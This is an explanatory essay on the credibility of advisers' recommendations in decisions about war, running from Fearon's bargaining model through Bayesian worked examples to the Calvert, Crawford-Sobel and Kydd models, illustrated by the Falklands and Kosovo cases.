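# Why advice against an adviser's known leaning carries special credibility in war decisions

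## The leader, the adviser and the problem of known leanings

Leaders deciding whether to go to war take advice from people whose general views on force they already know. Suppose a president is considering an invasion, and her secretary of state tells her that it will cost far more than the generals expect and advises against it. If he has opposed nearly every military operation of the past twenty years, she could have predicted his advice before the meeting. If he has supported nearly all of them, his advice would surprise her, and she may well want to know what he has seen this time.

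Political scientists and economists have asked whether a leader is right to treat the same advice differently depending on the adviser's known leaning, and whether leaders, voters and foreign governments actually do. An adviser's *leaning* is a tendency to favour or oppose the use of force that the adviser has before learning the facts of a particular case. *Against-leaning advice* is a recommendation opposite to the one that leaning would lead people to expect. Each person has a *threshold*, which is how strong the case for force must be before he or she favours it. A *hawk* has a lower threshold than other people, and a *dove* has a higher one. A hawk can still oppose a war if the case for it is weak enough.

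In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a study of American presidents and their advisers during the Cold War, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) name the air force general Curtis LeMay and the defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld as hawks, and the diplomats Cyrus Vance and George Ball as doves. In their account, hawks and doves disagree about what adversaries want and whether force works and is appropriate. Such beliefs can form decades before a crisis. Robert McNamara, for example, helped plan the bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which shaped his view of what bombing could do to North Vietnam.

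An adviser's leaning has to be knowable apart from the advice, or nobody could say that the advice went against it. Jost and colleagues note that researchers often call someone a hawk or a dove only after seeing which position that person took on the issue at hand. An official's post is an uncertain guide, because a defense department is not always the most hawkish part of a government. Karlin (2026), in *Shaping National Security Decisions*, recounts that during the American intervention in Lebanon in 1982–84, officials in the State Department and the White House wanted deeper military involvement while the Department of Defense resisted it. Parties' leanings can also change. Burrows (2026), in *Would a China War Scenario Break the Insiders' Hold?*, notes that in the 2024 dispute over aid to Ukraine the Democratic president was the hawk and the conservative Republicans were the doves, which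 reversed the older American pattern.

### Why a leader depends on advisers

By the mid-1960s American ambassadors were telegraphing home some 400,000 words a day, so somebody had to choose what reached the president. Jost and colleagues, who cite the figure, divide advisers' counsel into information, interpretation and recommendations. Even facts can be hard to establish. When reports of a second North Vietnamese attack on the destroyer *Maddox* reached Washington in August 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers spent hours trying to find out whether it had really happened. Interpretation is harder still to check. In 1950 an adviser could describe the fighting in Korea as a civil war or as communist aggression, and the two descriptions supported different policies.

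Before a war, the leader also needs forecasts of what it will cost, how likely it is to succeed and how hard the enemy will fight. These can be badly wrong. Karlin writes that American officials expected the Marines to stay in Lebanon for a few weeks. The Marines stayed for nearly two years, and the bombing of their barracks in Beirut killed 241 American personnel. A leader usually cannot verify such forecasts herself, so her view of the war depends partly on her view of the adviser who made them.

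### Hidden resolve and avoidable wars

Mistakes about the enemy's *resolve*, its willingness to fight rather than concede, can cause wars that both sides would have avoided with better information. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard statement of this argument. It starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree to it without fighting.

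Fearon's illustration is a dispute over $100. Either side can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 less $20), and both should prefer any split that leaves them with more than that. In general, if the thing in dispute is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. As long as fighting costs something, that range exists. (The result assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over.)

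States may still fail to settle within the range, because each has private information about its own strength and resolve. If both sides in the $100 dispute feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can give them both that much. Something like this happened in 1904, when the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances against Russia at about even and Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win.

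Ignorance of a rival's resolve does similar damage. To extend Fearon's example, suppose a government must make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and does not know what war would cost its rival. A rival that would lose $20 by fighting values war at $30, so it will give up as much as $70. A more resolute rival that would lose only $5 values war at $45 and will give up no more than $55. The government can safely demand $55. If it demands $70, it gets $70 from the less resolute rival and a war worth $30 to it from the other. The larger demand yields more on average if the chance of facing the less resolute rival is above five in eight. A government that takes this gamble and loses would have done better to know its rival's resolve, because it could then have demanded slightly less than $55 and left both sides better off than they were fighting.

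War has causes besides private information, and advice about resolve can do little about some of them. Fearon gives equal weight to commitment problems, in which a state would later have reason to break a bargain and the other side knows it. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is almost like explaining a coin toss.

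### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government may not be able to end another's ignorance of its intentions just by stating them. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German beliefs. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had the same reason to issue the warning whether it meant to fight or to back down, so the Germans could not tell from it which Russia would do.

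Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning that they affect the outcome only through what the listener infers. Fearon explains why cheap talk fails between rivals. If some announcement led the other side to demand less, every government would make it, whatever its true resolve, and the other side would learn nothing from it. A *costly signal* is an action that a less resolute state might not be willing to take. His examples include mobilizing troops, building weapons, signing alliances, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. These actions can be informative, but some show resolve by making war more likely.

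Private advice is cheap talk because an adviser risks almost nothing by saying "do not invade" in a closed room, so its credibility must come from what the leader knows about the adviser. The same is true of warnings delivered through a third party. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, correctly, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milosevic, and according to a Russian source the Russians told him to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) explains the difference with a model in which a messenger's credibility depends on whose side the messenger is on, though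 he also cites a dissenting account that the threat of invasion was not important in Belgrade.

### Three things that "bias" can mean

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) disputes the conventional wisdom that good advisers are neutral. People who call an adviser biased may have quite different faults in mind.

One kind of leaning is a tilt in judgement. Kahneman and Renshon (2009) say in *Hawkish Biases* that a bias exists when errors are more likely in one direction than in the other. Most drivers, for instance, overrate their skill, and few underrate it. An adviser with a hawkish tilt honestly reports what he believes, but he too often believes that the enemy is dangerous or that victory will come easily. Such judgements can seldom be checked against an objective measure in war, so Kahneman and Renshon use as their standard the opinion of a knowledgeable observer with no stake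 in the matter.

Advisers can prefer different outcomes without either being wrong about the facts. Two advisers can agree that an invasion has a 60% chance of success and would take 5,000 lives, yet disagree about whether it is worth it. Kydd defines bias in mediators as this kind of preference. A mediator is biased towards one party if, where the two parties want opposite things, the mediator would rather see that party get its way. Someone with such a bias may understand the facts and still slant a report to get the result they prefer.

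Leaders may also act on career or party interests that have little to do with the war. On Burrows's account, Johnson made many of his decisions to go on fighting in Vietnam to serve other ends, such as protecting his domestic programme in Congress. Burrows also writes that Barack Obama, who opposed a large troop increase in Afghanistan in 2009, felt a political need to show that Democrats were not "wimps". The same pressure can even lead advisers to argue against their known leanings, since a dove who fears looking weak has a reason to recommend force that is unrelated to whether force is wise.

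One person can have all three at once, but they call for different responses. A leader can correct for a steady tilt if she knows its size, as she would for a scale that reads two pounds heavy. An adviser who wants a particular outcome may anticipate the correction and choose his words to defeat it. With an ambitious adviser, the leader needs to know what he stands to gain from each answer he could give.

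Formal models rest on different assumptions about the adviser, and a conclusion that holds for one model may fail for another. In a *fixed-tilt model*, the adviser errs toward one side with set probabilities and does not choose words for effect. The usual starting point is Calvert's 1985 article in the *Journal of Politics*, which treats advice as imperfect information for a rational decision maker. Other models, including Kydd's, have a *strategic adviser*, who has preferences over the outcome and chooses what to say to get it. Advisers can also differ in competence. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), the leader chooses between a politically aligned adviser and a better informed but more biased one.

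### Bayes' rule with a neutral adviser

It helps to begin with an adviser who has no leaning at all. He studies the evidence and reaches the right answer 80% of the time, whether the right answer is force or restraint, and he reports what he concludes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which his advice should move the leader:

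posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the leader's probability that force is wise before she hears the advice, and the *posterior* is her probability afterwards. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the advice if one state of the world holds divided by its probability if the other does.

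This adviser recommends force in 80% of the cases where force is wise and, by mistake, in 20% of the cases where it is unwise. The ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. A leader who started at 50% multiplies odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and arrives at 4 to 1, which is 80%. If he recommends restraint instead, the ratio is one quarter and she falls to 20%. Leaders who start elsewhere end elsewhere:

| Prior that force is wise | After he recommends force | After he recommends restraint |
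|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

A leader who is already 90% sure that force is wise will still think it more likely wise than not after this adviser tells her to hold back, so advice can be sound and well understood and still not change her decision.

The rule applies equally to a single fact on which the decision depends. In the $100 dispute, a government that sees a 70% chance of facing the less resolute rival should make the large demand. If an adviser who is right about such things 80% of the time warns that the rival is the resolute one, the odds of facing the less resolute rival drop from 7:3 to 7:12, or about 37%, and the smaller demand becomes the better choice.

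The multiplier of 4 depends on the adviser being equally prone to both mistakes. If an adviser would recommend restraint whatever the evidence, his advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the leader's beliefs. Most real advisers with known leanings fall between these two cases, and the leader has to judge the ratio for each recommendation they might make.

Leaders may also fail to reason this way. Kahneman and Renshon argue that when a hawk and a dove give a leader conflicting advice, common errors of thinking will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. They draw on experiments that did not involve conflict and offer the claim as a hypothesis for historians to test. If they are right, the leader needs to correct for her own bias toward hawkish arguments as well as for the adviser's leaning.

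### The audiences and the evidence

Advice given in private has one audience, the leader. Once it becomes public, citizens at home and the foreign rival hear it too.

A well-known adviser can give a leader legitimacy and political cover with the domestic public. In January 2003 George W. Bush asked his secretary of state, Colin Powell, to endorse the decision to invade Iraq. Powell agreed, although he had tried to raise concerns six months earlier. Karlin attributes the value of Powell's support to his office and to the respect he commanded in the United States and abroad. An *endorsement* here means public support for a government's policy on force, and opposition parties can also give one. Leaders can also act against their own known leanings, as Richard Nixon, a fierce opponent of communism, did when he opened relations with China.

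The foreign rival wants to know whether the government it faces will fight. It has good reason to discount that government's own threats, so it may pay attention to what other politicians in the same country say about those threats. Each audience knows different things about the speaker. The president may have known a general for years as a cautious man, while the public or a rival's intelligence service may see him as no different from any other soldier.

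Several kinds of evidence bear on how these audiences respond. Formal models show what a rational listener should conclude under stated assumptions, but not whether real listeners do so. Survey experiments vary who gives the advice and keep the rest of the story the same, usually with ordinary citizens and invented crises. Statistical studies use records of real decisions. Jost and colleagues, for example, gathered transcripts of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. However, leaders choose whom to invite to such meetings. Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey had opposed escalation. Historical cases can show what an adviser said and how the leader interpreted it, though the famous ones may not be typical. Researchers have also begun to test language models as advisers on the use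 of force, and they can ask a model the same question many times, which they cannot do with a senior official.

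## Models of an adviser with a fixed tilt

A leader can sometimes gain more from an adviser who shares her leaning than from a neutral one who is right more often. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that this can follow from rational choice alone, without any liking for agreeable news.

### Calvert's model and its use in foreign policy

In Calvert's model, the decision maker does not know how her options would turn out, so she picks the one with the best expected result for her. An adviser can reduce her uncertainty, but it often takes effort to obtain and absorb his advice, and he makes mistakes.

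The adviser has a fixed tilt and, as Kydd points out, no stake in the outcome, so the leader need not wonder whether he is lying. She only has to judge the likelihood ratio of his advice. The next section covers a different model, for advisers who deliberately distort the truth.

An adviser is useful to a leader only if his advice could change her decision. If she would choose war today, advice to fight changes nothing, so she gains from consulting him only if he sometimes advises restraint and she then has good reason to follow him. A neutral adviser will advise restraint fairly often, including in some cases where war is wise, so a leader who is confident enough that war is right should go ahead despite his advice. An adviser who shares her leaning will seldom advise restraint, but when he does, she has more reason to stop. A rational leader may therefore prefer an adviser whose bias matches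 her own initial view.

Psychologists called this kind of behaviour *selective exposure* or *bolstering*, which roughly mean seeking out information that supports what one already thinks, and usually treated it as a failing. Calvert argues that it is rational "under certain reasonable circumstances", even if biased advice is no easier to get than other advice and has no value in itself.

Myers applied the model to foreign policy. In her account, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the leader to a policy's harmful consequences before the leader commits to it. She thinks such warnings matter especially to leaders who will have to answer for foreign policy mistakes. Her three historical examples can show that the mechanism operates in real governments, but not how often. She also claims that a neutral adviser cannot provide this information, but a numerical example shows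 that this is true only for some leaders.

### A hawk and a neutral adviser compared

Suppose, for illustration, that a hawk advises war in 95% of the cases where war is wise and in 60% of the cases where it is unwise. He therefore advises restraint in 5% of the wise cases and 40% of the unwise ones. His advice against war has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.40/0.05), while his advice for war has a ratio of only 1.58 (0.95/0.60). The neutral adviser from the previous section, who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case, has a ratio of 4 whichever way he advises.

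Now take a leader who starts out 85% sure that war is wise, and imagine 2,000 decisions like hers:

| Advice | War is wise (1,700 cases) | War is unwise (300 cases) | Probability that war is wise, given this advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk advises war | 1,615 | 180 | 90.0% |
| Hawk advises restraint | 85 | 120 | 41.5% |
| Neutral adviser advises war | 1,360 | 60 | 95.8% |
| Neutral adviser advises restraint | 340 | 240 | 58.6% |

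Without advice she would fight every time and be right in 85% of cases. The neutral adviser cannot improve on that, because war is still more likely to be wise than unwise after he advises restraint, and she should fight anyway. If she always followed his advice, she would be right only 80% of the time. When the hawk advises restraint, the chance that war is wise falls below 50%, so she holds back. She avoids 120 unwise wars and gives up 85 wise ones, which raises her share of correct decisions to 86.75%.

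The improvement is small and depends on the leader's prior. The next table gives the share of correct decisions for leaders with different priors, assuming each leader follows advice only when she should. It includes a dove, the hawk's mirror image, who advises restraint in 95% of unwise cases and 60% of wise ones.

| Prior that war is wise | No adviser | Neutral adviser | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
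| 15% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 86.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 81.25% | 75% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 86.75% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A leader who thinks war is as likely to be right as wrong should ask the neutral adviser, who is correct 80% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the hawk. The hawk becomes the better choice when her prior belief that war is right reaches about 73%, and he stays useful up to about 89%. Above that, she should choose war even if he advises against it, so she has no reason to consult any of these advisers. The dove can't help a leader whose prior is 85%, because she would choose war whatever he said. Even if he advised restraint, she would still be 78% sure that war was right.

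In these figures, the two mistakes are equally bad, but many people would say that fighting an unwise war is worse than forgoing a wise one. If it is three times as bad, the leader should fight only when she is at least 75% sure. The neutral adviser's "no" leaves her at 58.6%, which is now low enough to stop her. If a forgone wise war counts as a loss of 1 and an unwise war as a loss of 3, her expected loss at a prior of 85% is 0.45 without advice, 0.31 with the hawk and 0.26 with the neutral adviser. The hawk is the better adviser only if her prior is between about 89% and 96%. This complicates Myers's point about accountability, because a leader who expects voters to punish a failed war has more to gain from a good warning but should get it from the neutral adviser unless she is very confident.

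### How telling the advice is and how often it comes

At a prior of 85%, the hawk advises restraint in 205 cases out of 2,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% the leader hears a "yes", becomes slightly more confident and does what she would have done anyway. When a leader would fight without advice and holds back on hearing "no", her gain in correct decisions is

gain = P(no) × [2 × P(unwise given no) − 1]

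where P means "the probability of". The first factor is how often the adviser says "no", and the factor in brackets grows as his "no" becomes more telling. For the hawk they are 0.1025 and about 0.17, and their product is 1.75 percentage points.

A more extreme hawk advises against war less often, but that advice is more informative when it comes. The table compares several advisers for the same leader at 85%, again with illustrative numbers.

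| Adviser | Says "no" when war is unwise | Says "no" when war is wise | Likelihood ratio of "no" | How often she hears "no" | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 4 | 29% | 85% (she ignores him) |
| Mild hawk | 60% | 10% | 6 | 17.5% | 85.5% |
| Hawk in the example | 40% | 5% | 8 | 10.25% | 86.75% |
| Strong hawk | 20% | 1% | 20 | 3.85% | 87.15% |
| Extreme hawk | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.8% | 85.7% |
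| Always advises war | 0% | 0% | none | never | 85% |

The extreme hawk's "no" has a ratio of 50, but he says it less than once in a hundred decisions, and the leader does better with the strong hawk. An adviser who always follows his leaning gives the leader no information. If he did say "no", she could not use Bayes' rule to interpret it, because she had given it a probability of zero in both kinds of case.

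The trade-off also appears if advisers differ in their thresholds. In Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997), which builds on Calvert's work, the adviser sees exactly how good a project is and recommends it if it clears his own threshold. He has preferences over the outcome, but an honest answer serves them when he can say only "yes" or "no". Applied to war, suppose the strength of the case for force can lie anywhere from −10 to +10 with equal probability, and a hawkish leader favours force whenever it is above −4. A dove with a threshold of +3 says "no" to everything from −10 to +3. The average of those cases is −3.5, which is still above her threshold, so she ignores him. An extreme hawk with a threshold of −8 says "no" only to cases below that, so he recommends the wars between −8 and −4 that she would rather avoid. The best adviser for her shares her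 threshold of −4.

### Advisers who leave things out

So far the adviser's errors have been false recommendations, but he can also be biased in what he leaves out, and then the leader should choose differently. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) compares the two kinds of bias in a laboratory game. A player who knows the mix of colours in an urn must guess whether a ball drawn from it is green or orange, and can consult one of two computerized advisers with opposite biases.

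In the false-report version, the adviser biased toward green always says "green" when the ball is green and wrongly says "green" 30% of the time when it is orange. The adviser biased toward orange makes the opposite mistake, calling 30% of green balls orange. If 75% of the balls are green, a player who consults the green-biased adviser guesses right 92.5% of the time, against 77.5% with the orange-biased one, which matches Calvert's result. A neutral adviser who errs 15% of the time on each colour would give 85%, so the neutral source is not always the best choice.

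In the omission version, neither adviser says anything false. The green-biased adviser reveals a green ball 70% of the time and an orange one 30% of the time, and otherwise stays silent. Now the player with mostly green balls should consult the orange-biased adviser, because guesses are then correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% with the green-biased adviser. The orange-biased adviser usually reports an orange ball, so his silence is good evidence that the ball is green.

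A leader who favours war therefore needs to know how her hawkish adviser's bias affects his advice. If he weighs all the evidence but sometimes reaches the wrong conclusion, she may benefit from consulting him. If what he reports is accurate but he tends to leave out bad news, she should consult a dove, who would report it. Real advisers probably do some of both.

The 344 people in the experiment often chose the worse adviser. They picked the better one 64% of the time in the false-report version and 52% in the omission version, where guessing would have given 50%. When one adviser was plainly better, they were right 89% of the time, so the game itself did not confuse them. Many chose the adviser whose bias matched the urn, and as many players followed this rule throughout as chose correctly throughout. A leader who surrounds herself with people who agree with her may therefore be acting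 out of habit, even if her choice looks like Calvert's reasoning.

People can also err in the other direction. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that when one source was more reliable than the other, people tended to consult it even when their strong priors made the other source more informative. Someone who did this with a prior of 85% would pick the neutral adviser and learn nothing that could change the decision.

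### Whether leaders should listen mostly to like-minded advisers

Calvert's result applies to a leader who can consult only one adviser, leans strongly but not overwhelmingly toward war, and knows how often that adviser errs in each direction. It does not by itself justify filling a cabinet with people who agree with the leader.

The results change considerably when the leader has more than one adviser. Suppose the leader at 85% can hear two people whose errors are independent. With two copies of the hawk, she should hold back only if both say "no", and she will be right 87.2% of the time. With the hawk and the neutral adviser she is right about 89% of the time, and with two neutral advisers 91.2%. One neutral "no" was too weak to stop her, but two are strong enough, and two neutral advisers both say "no" more often than two hawks do. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence,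 since a second adviser who has read the same cables and repeats the first one's mistakes adds little. Migrow and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a politically aligned adviser may share redundant information.

The hawk's advantage also disappears if the leader slightly misjudges him. If she believes that he opposes 5% of wise wars but he really opposes 10%, she still holds back whenever he says "no", and her share of correct decisions falls to 82.5%, which is worse than with no adviser. In this example, he stops being useful once the true figure passes about 7%.

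A leader probably could not measure an official's error rates that precisely. In twenty past decisions like this one, the hawk would have said "no" about twice, and if the government took his advice, nobody knows how the war would have gone. Officials also tend to trust their own estimates too much. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), statements that national security officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain of every answer. The study did not ask them to rate their colleagues, but it gives little reason to expect that they could tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

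She may even be wrong about which way he leans. Advice against an adviser's leaning is surprising by definition, and one explanation for the surprise is that the listener misjudged the leaning. Suppose she is 90% sure that he is the hawk in the example and allows a 10% chance that he is the mirror-image dove. If he advises restraint, which a dove would do far more often, her probability that he is a dove should rise from 10% to about 41%. Her probability that war is wise falls only to 57%, so she still goes to war.

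Two people who disagree about an adviser's leaning can also end up further apart after hearing the same advice. A leader and her deputy might both start at 85% and hear the same man advise restraint. If she thinks he is the hawk and her deputy thinks he is the dove, she will drop to 41.5% and the deputy only to 78%. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that when people are uncertain and disagree about the bias in public information, they can easily end up in lasting disagreement, even if everyone reasons by Bayes' rule. In some cases, more exposure to the same sources drives their opinions further apart.

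Overconfidence about the war itself can make a like-minded adviser more useful than a neutral one. Imagine a leader who is 85% sure that war is wise, in a class of cases where it is wise only 60% of the time. If she consults the neutral adviser, she will ignore his "no" and be right 60% of the time. If she consults the hawk, she will heed his "no" and be right 73% of the time. She would do best to correct her prior and then consult the neutral adviser, which would make her right 80% of the time. So there is some case for giving an overconfident leader a like-minded adviser if nobody can make her less confident, but this doesn't show that she chose her adviser wisely.

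Relying on such advisers can then entrench her view. The hawk usually says "yes", and one "yes" takes her from 85% to 90%. If she later hears an independent "no" from an equally reliable hawk, she falls only to 53% and still goes to war. Her probabilistic reasoning is sound, because the frequent small rises and rare large falls balance out on average. But she will usually become surer of what she already thought and harder to talk out of war. Wing Suen's *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) examines what happens when people prefer like-minded advisers for reasons like Calvert's. Their opinions can polarize and they take longer to learn, and if information is costly the bias can become permanent.

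The fixed-tilt model takes each adviser's error rates as given, but in practice they depend partly on how hard he looks for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) study advisers who want the same things as the decision maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees with her more has a stronger incentive to gather information, but he also discloses less of what he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that she should choose someone who disagrees with her at least a little.

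## Models of an adviser who chooses what to say

A leader can judge how informative a strategic adviser's recommendation is only by working out what the adviser would have said if the facts had been different, which depends on what the adviser wants.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Most models of advisers who choose what to say build on *Strategic Information Transmission*, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In its model, one person knows something and can send a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message itself doesn't affect either person's payoff. The further apart their preferences are, the less the informed person can convey. Kydd's example of aligned preferences is two people arranging to meet, who have no reason to mislead each other about where they will be. Rival governments in a crisis have preferences so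 far apart that they can convey little to each other.

Suppose a general knows how large a force an operation needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the president knows only that every value is equally likely. The president wants to send exactly what is needed, and the general always wants to send 0.1 more. If she took his figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each, and if she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add more. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

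The general can still tell her something. Suppose he says "small" when the operation needs less than 0.3 and "large" when it needs more. She then sends the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". If the true need is exactly 0.3, he would like her to send 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two words. If the need is lower, he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him.

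The president learns more from "small", the answer that goes against the general's leaning, because it narrows the need to a range 0.3 wide, while "large" leaves a range of 0.7. The dividing line is at 0.5 minus twice the difference between what the two of them want, so it moves down as that difference grows. If the general wanted 0.25 more than the president, the line would reach zero and she would learn nothing from his advice.

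### What a hawk's "yes" and "no" prove

When the only question is whether to go to war, a hawk's "no" can be conclusive. Suppose the strength of the case for war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The leader favors war if it is above 0.45, and her hawkish adviser favors war if it is above 0.30. Only the adviser knows how strong the case is.

| Strength of the case | What the hawk advises | What the leader would want if she knew |
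|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Restraint | Restraint |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | War | Restraint |
| Above 0.45 | War | War |

If the hawk says "no", the case must be weaker than 0.30, well short of her own threshold, so she can safely follow him. He says "yes" to anything from 0.30 to 1, a range 0.70 wide, and in 0.15 of that range she would rather hold back. His "yes" therefore misleads her 0.15/0.70, or 21%, of the time. She should still follow it, because the case averages 0.65 when he says "yes". Since she follows both answers, he always gets the decision he wants and would only lose by lying.

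She initially puts the chance that the case clears her threshold at 55%. The hawk says "yes" whenever the case clears it and a third of the time when it doesn't, so his "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3 and, by Bayes' rule, raises her estimate to 79%. He never says "no" when the case clears her threshold, so his "no" lowers her estimate to zero. The fixed-tilt hawk's "no" had a likelihood ratio of only 8 against war, because he sometimes opposed wise wars by mistake.

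She also needs to know less about this adviser than about the fixed-tilt one. Any threshold below 0.45 makes his "no" safe to follow, so she only has to be right that he is more willing to fight than she is. But the argument assumes that he reads the case correctly and cares only whether this war happens. If he sometimes misreads it, his "no" is strong evidence rather than proof.

The result is reversed for a dove. If his threshold is 0.60, he says "yes" only when the case for war is stronger than that, so she can go to war on his word. He says "no" to every case from 0 to 0.60, and this misleads her in 0.15/0.60, or 25%, of those cases. She follows his "no" too, because the average case behind it is 0.30.

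Some leaders should ignore a hawk's "yes". The leader with a threshold of 0.45 never has reason to, because the average case is 0.50 and she would go to war without any advice. A more cautious leader, with a threshold of 0.70, would stay at peace without advice, and the hawk's "yes" raises the average case only to 0.65, still below her threshold. In general, a leader should ignore a "yes" when the midpoint between the hawk's threshold and 1 is below her own threshold. The leader at 0.70 should therefore ignore a "yes" from any hawk with a threshold below 0.40.

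Such a hawk's "no" doesn't help her either, since she was going to stay at peace anyway. Telling her that this case is overwhelming wouldn't persuade her, because he would say so about every war he wanted, which is every case above 0.30. She would learn no more from it than from a plain "yes". By the same reasoning, the leader at 0.45 should ignore the "no" of any dove whose threshold is above 0.90.

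### Why a neutral peacemaker is hard to believe

In Kydd's model, someone who is neutral between two states and simply wants peace cannot credibly advise either of them to give way. The model is about mediators, but Kydd acknowledges that its structure may seem to describe an adviser, because the mediator speaks to one side before that side bargains.

The model has two states, a holder and a rival. The holder has most of what is in dispute and would rather keep things as they are than fight. The rival might or might not prefer to fight. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, it was the holder and Britain was the rival.

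In Kydd's numerical example, the thing in dispute is worth 1. The holder has 0.6 of it (*s* = 0.6) but would win a war with a probability of only 0.4 (*p* = 0.4). War would cost the rival between 0 and 0.4 (*k* = 0.4), and only the rival knows the exact cost. The rival's expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 minus that cost, compared with the 0.4 it has now. It therefore prefers war to the status quo if war would cost it less than 0.2, which is true half the time. A rival that prefers war is termed resolute here, and one that does not is termed weak.

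The mediator has private information about which kind the rival is, though it is wrong 40% of the time. He tells the holder either "weak" or "resolute". The holder then proposes a division, and the rival accepts it or goes to war. The mediator needs his own source of information, such as an intelligence service, because the rival would claim to be resolute even if he were weak.

If war would also cost the holder 0.3, its best proposal under Kydd's formulas is to keep 0.45 without advice, 0.50 if it believes a report that the rival is weak, and about 0.42 if it believes a report that the rival is resolute. The more it keeps, the more likely the rival is to fight. The table shows the mediator's estimate of the chance of war if the holder believes him.

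| What the mediator has learned | Chance of war if he says "weak" | Chance of war if he says "resolute" |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is probably weak | 20% | 3.3% |
| The rival is probably resolute | 30% | 5% |

A mediator who only wants to avoid war will always say "resolute", because saying it makes war much less likely whatever he has learned. The holder can see this, so it learns nothing from his warning, even when the warning is true, and keeps 0.45, as it would have without him.

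The holder will believe "resolute" only if the mediator would have said "weak" had he thought so, despite the added risk of war. He would say "weak" only if he also wants the holder to keep more of what is in dispute. Kydd measures this bias by how much the mediator values each extra unit the holder keeps. The holder's own value is 1, a neutral mediator's is 0, and a mediator who favours the rival has a negative value.

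If the mediator's cost of war is also 0.3, his bias must lie between about 0.78 and 1.38 for him to be credible. Below that range he says "resolute" whatever he has learned. Above it he always says "weak", because he would rather the holder risk war than make a concession that the holder itself would think prudent. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king". A credible mediator therefore weighs the holder's gains against the danger of war roughly as the holder does.

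Both limits are proportional to the harm war would do to the mediator. If that harm is only 0.15, the range falls to between 0.39 and 0.69, and a mediator who values the holder's share exactly as much as the holder does is now too reckless to be believed. An adviser can share all of a leader's aims and still be a poor judge of when she should show restraint, if a war would do him little harm.

The range is narrow in this example because the mediator's information is poor. If he were wrong only 10% of the time, his bias could be anywhere between about 0.17 and 13.5. Even a well-informed mediator needs some sympathy for the listener, though only a little.

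Kydd also concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely, but his own example gives this only limited support. Without a mediator, the chance of war is 12.5%. With an honest one, it is 20% half the time and 5% the other half, which also averages 12.5%. The holder does slightly better because it concedes less to rivals who are probably weak, but the two states fight just as often. With the better-informed mediator, who errs 10% of the time, the holder also benefits, and the chance of war falls to 5%.

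Kydd stresses that his reason for valuing biased advice differs from Calvert's. Calvert's adviser is useful because advice he gives against his own bias is so informative, whereas in Kydd's model "only biased mediators are honest".

The two arguments are similar. Kydd's neutral mediator does not mind who gets what as long as nobody fights, so from the holder's point of view he is an extreme dove. His warnings, like the "no" of a dove whose threshold is above 0.90, are not credible because he would give them whatever the facts. The credible mediator, like the hawk, would have told the listener to stand firm if the facts had allowed it.

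### Haig in 1982 and Chernomyrdin in 1999

Kydd uses his model to explain why Galtieri dismissed Haig's warning in 1982 and why Milosevic gave way after Chernomyrdin's visit in 1999. Haig wrote in his memoirs that he sympathized with the British, although he tried to act impartially because he believed an honest broker must be neutral. If he wanted Argentina to leave the islands, he had reason to say Britain would fight, even if he doubted it. Kydd's model implies that Galtieri would have had no more reason to believe Haig if Haig had been truly neutral.

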